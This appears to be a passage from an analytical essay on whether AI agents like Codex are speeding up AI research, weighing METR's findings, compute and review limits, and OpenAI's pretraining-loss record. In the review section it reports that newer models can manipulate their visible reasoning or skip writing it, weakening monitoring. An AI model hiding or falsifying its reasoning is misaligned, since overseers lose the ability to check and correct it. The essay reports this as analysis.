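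Cotra's calculation also depends heavily on what caused Anthropic's acceleration. She starts from METR's judgement that it was mostly AI, but METR's reasons are redacted. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (nostalgebraist, 2024), a thread of short posts still being added to in November 2026, suggests reinforcement learning as another possible cause. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which learn through reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Coding agents weren't good enough then to explain the change. Anthropic's models sped up by a similar factor about a year later. Perhaps Anthropic got the same benefit from reinforcement learning later, in which case its researchers needn't be working ten times as fast.

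Epoch AI also found that capabilities accelerated around the time reasoning models appeared. One of its four measures, based on machine-learning tasks with only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. This fits the idea that the acceleration came from a particular kind of training, which helped less on tasks it hadn't targeted.

Mowshowitz (2026) says in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR had much more information than nostalgebraist, and that its researchers hadn't expected a large effect. That makes METR's judgement more credible, but outsiders still have to take it partly on trust.

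### What could slow the loop down

Researchers need GPUs to test their ideas. On the most pessimistic view, extra research labour is nearly worthless without more GPUs. Anthropic's progress sped up even though its training compute did not grow any faster. Davidson counts this as evidence against the pessimistic view, if AI caused the speedup. He finds it more plausible that compute will eventually limit progress to several times today's pace. One reply is that better methods also reduce the compute experiments need, so a method that halves it would let the same chips run twice as many tests. But some methods may show their advantage only in very large models, and tests on smaller models would miss them.

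Experiments also take time. By outside estimates, the largest training runs take three to four months, and an agent that thinks ten times as fast still has to wait for the result. Labs can reduce the waiting by testing ideas on small models and overlapping their large runs. Training can get faster too. METR (2026) reported in April that 77 successive records in a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed quality had made training 31 times as fast. An AI agent is credited on only four of the records, each time alongside a person, and METR called the agents' contributions relatively shallow. A company that makes training this much more efficient may use the savings to train a larger model, which takes just as long.

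People still choose which ideas to pursue. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does tasks with checkable answers and how well it does open-ended ones. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and take the automation of AI research seriously, but don't assume that it leads to superintelligence. They think changes in people and organizations will determine how fast AI affects society. OpenAI gives some support to the idea of a chasm, since high-level planning was a minimal share of its agents' output. It also expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the bottleneck, as Amdahl's law implies.

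The best reply is that the range of things AI can do keeps growing. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* (2026), published a week after GPT-5.3-Codex was released, the policy writer Dean Ball called it an early stage and expected the scale of automation to expand considerably within a year. OpenAI's figures on agent use have already proved him right. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extended the trend in Anthropic's internal data and found that Claude would lead research there by mid-2027 and might almost fully automate it by the end of that year. But agents can do far more work without getting much better at choosing research questions, so the amount of automated work could keep growing for some time before it included this hardest part.

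Review could become the tightest limit on how fast the tool improves. The Codex team already complains about having too much code to read, and a change to a training method can be harder to judge than a change to an app. Kahn reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects a lack of confidence in monitoring to "increasingly" hold back AI progress. One of the company's main ways to check a model is to read the reasoning it writes while working, but newer models can manipulate that reasoning and sometimes complete complex tasks without writing any. AI reviewers can help with the volume, as they do for Codex, but people still need to know whether to trust them.

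How much review slows the loop depends on how much of it companies are willing to skip, because they can merge changes that nobody has understood, whereas they can't run experiments without chips. OpenAI wrote in September 2026 that it doesn't yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely with aligned systems. It added that rapid self-improvement isn't necessarily something it should pursue, and promised to slow or stop development if it couldn't make its systems safe enough. It is nevertheless trying to build an automated AI researcher, partly because it hopes the system would help with safety research. Kahn finds a similar tension in Pachocki's position. Pachocki hopes that slowdowns become common, but says the strongest argument for training smarter models quickly is the need to build defences.

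### OpenAI's pretraining record

If Codex is helping OpenAI build better models at an increasing rate, that acceleration should eventually be measurable in the models. In a July note, METR (2026) pointed out that such evidence always comes late, because nobody can measure an improvement until it is in a model. The closest thing to a test so far is the record of pretraining losses that OpenAI published on 22 November 2026.

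A model in pretraining learns to predict the next token in a text. For each token, its loss is

−log(probability it gave to the correct token)

If the model gave the correct token a probability of 50 percent, the loss is 0.69. At 90 percent, it is 0.11. The average loss over text the model hasn't seen is the pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity. A lower number means better prediction. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist argues that progress in prediction is the key to understanding progress in AI, and that companies should use the measure to set shared safety standards. He acknowledges that publishing the record gives competitors a clearer idea of where OpenAI stands.

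*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, METR, 2026) fits two straight lines to the losses of 13 OpenAI models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same unseen text from OpenAI's own codebase. The lines meet in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before then and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, or 7.1 times as fast. If these losses are in natural logarithms, perplexity fell by about 2 percent a year before February 2026 and about 14 percent a year afterwards. By the fitted lines, loss fell more between February and November 2026 than in the more than three years before.

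Under the usual scaling laws, each doubling of compute reduces loss by less than the one before, so steady growth in compute alone should have led to a slowdown. Either something else must have changed or compute grew unusually fast.

The timing makes Codex an attractive explanation for the recent improvement in pretraining, because it fits the early stages of a feedback loop. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3, and OpenAI called GPT-5.3-Codex the first model to help create itself. Agent use at the company then grew very quickly, and loss continued to fall.

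### Why the record doesn't show that Codex caused it

The break came too early for Codex to be a good explanation of how it began. OpenAI must have pretrained a model released in February earlier, when the median researcher barely used agents and monitoring training runs with them was still an experiment. The best Codex model that winter could explain only about one in twelve of the problems that had held up OpenAI's projects. It might have found an important bug, but it probably didn't transform pretraining.

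Another good explanation doesn't involve agents. In *gw's Shortform*, a series of posts on LessWrong, gw (2026) points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Greg Brockman described a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Once OpenAI had solved its pretraining problems, it could apply the accumulated ideas and use computing power that it hadn't been able to use well. On this account, people did most of the work between 2024 and early 2026, and the results arrived together. gw doesn't claim to know this happened, but calls it the hypothesis that other explanations have to beat, which seems fair for the first part of the fall.

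The sevenfold figure looks more dramatic because progress was slow in the years before the break. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, because most of the progress came from later stages of training. The exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model with a loss similar to GPT-5.5's. Part of the apparent acceleration therefore returned OpenAI to a level it had already reached with a larger model.

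Better data could also have reduced the loss. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Newer data made training 12 times as efficient, while newer model designs and training methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. Agents can help collect and clean data, but OpenAI didn't mention this among the model's contributions in its account of GPT-5.3-Codex. The test text is OpenAI's code, so a model trained on more code like it could predict it better without improving as much at other things. If Codex wrote some of the test code, later models might also predict it better simply because they were trained on similar AI-written code.

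Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Loss per token depends on token length, so the early part of the record may not be comparable with the rest unless OpenAI corrected for this. He also notes that the amount of test text is small. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artifact, though Mowshowitz doubts that it is.

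Even if pretraining has really accelerated, the finished models aren't necessarily improving seven times as fast. Pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, as Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and o3 had nearly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Two such indexes don't show the break in OpenAI's loss, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an AI-written summary of a METR note from 5 December. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how much they benefit from generating more tokens.

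The case for Codex is stronger for models released later in the year. OpenAI's researchers said that it helped generate key insights about pretraining for GPT-6.2 Astra, and by then agents were doing far more of the company's work. But Pachocki puts the big effect in the future. He warned that AI-driven research could bring rapid breakthroughs in training as early as 2027, as Kanchwala reports in *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*.

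To separate Codex's contribution from the others, outsiders would need to know how much compute each model used, when OpenAI adopted the main changes to its methods and data, and which of those changes agents had proposed. Results from the next few models will also help. If OpenAI was mostly catching up on two years of delayed research, the fall in loss should slow once it has used up the backlog. If Codex is improving the models that power it by enough to more than offset the growing difficulty of making progress, the fall should keep getting steeper. Nine months of data is too little to distinguish these two explanations, and METR fits a single straight line to the whole period.
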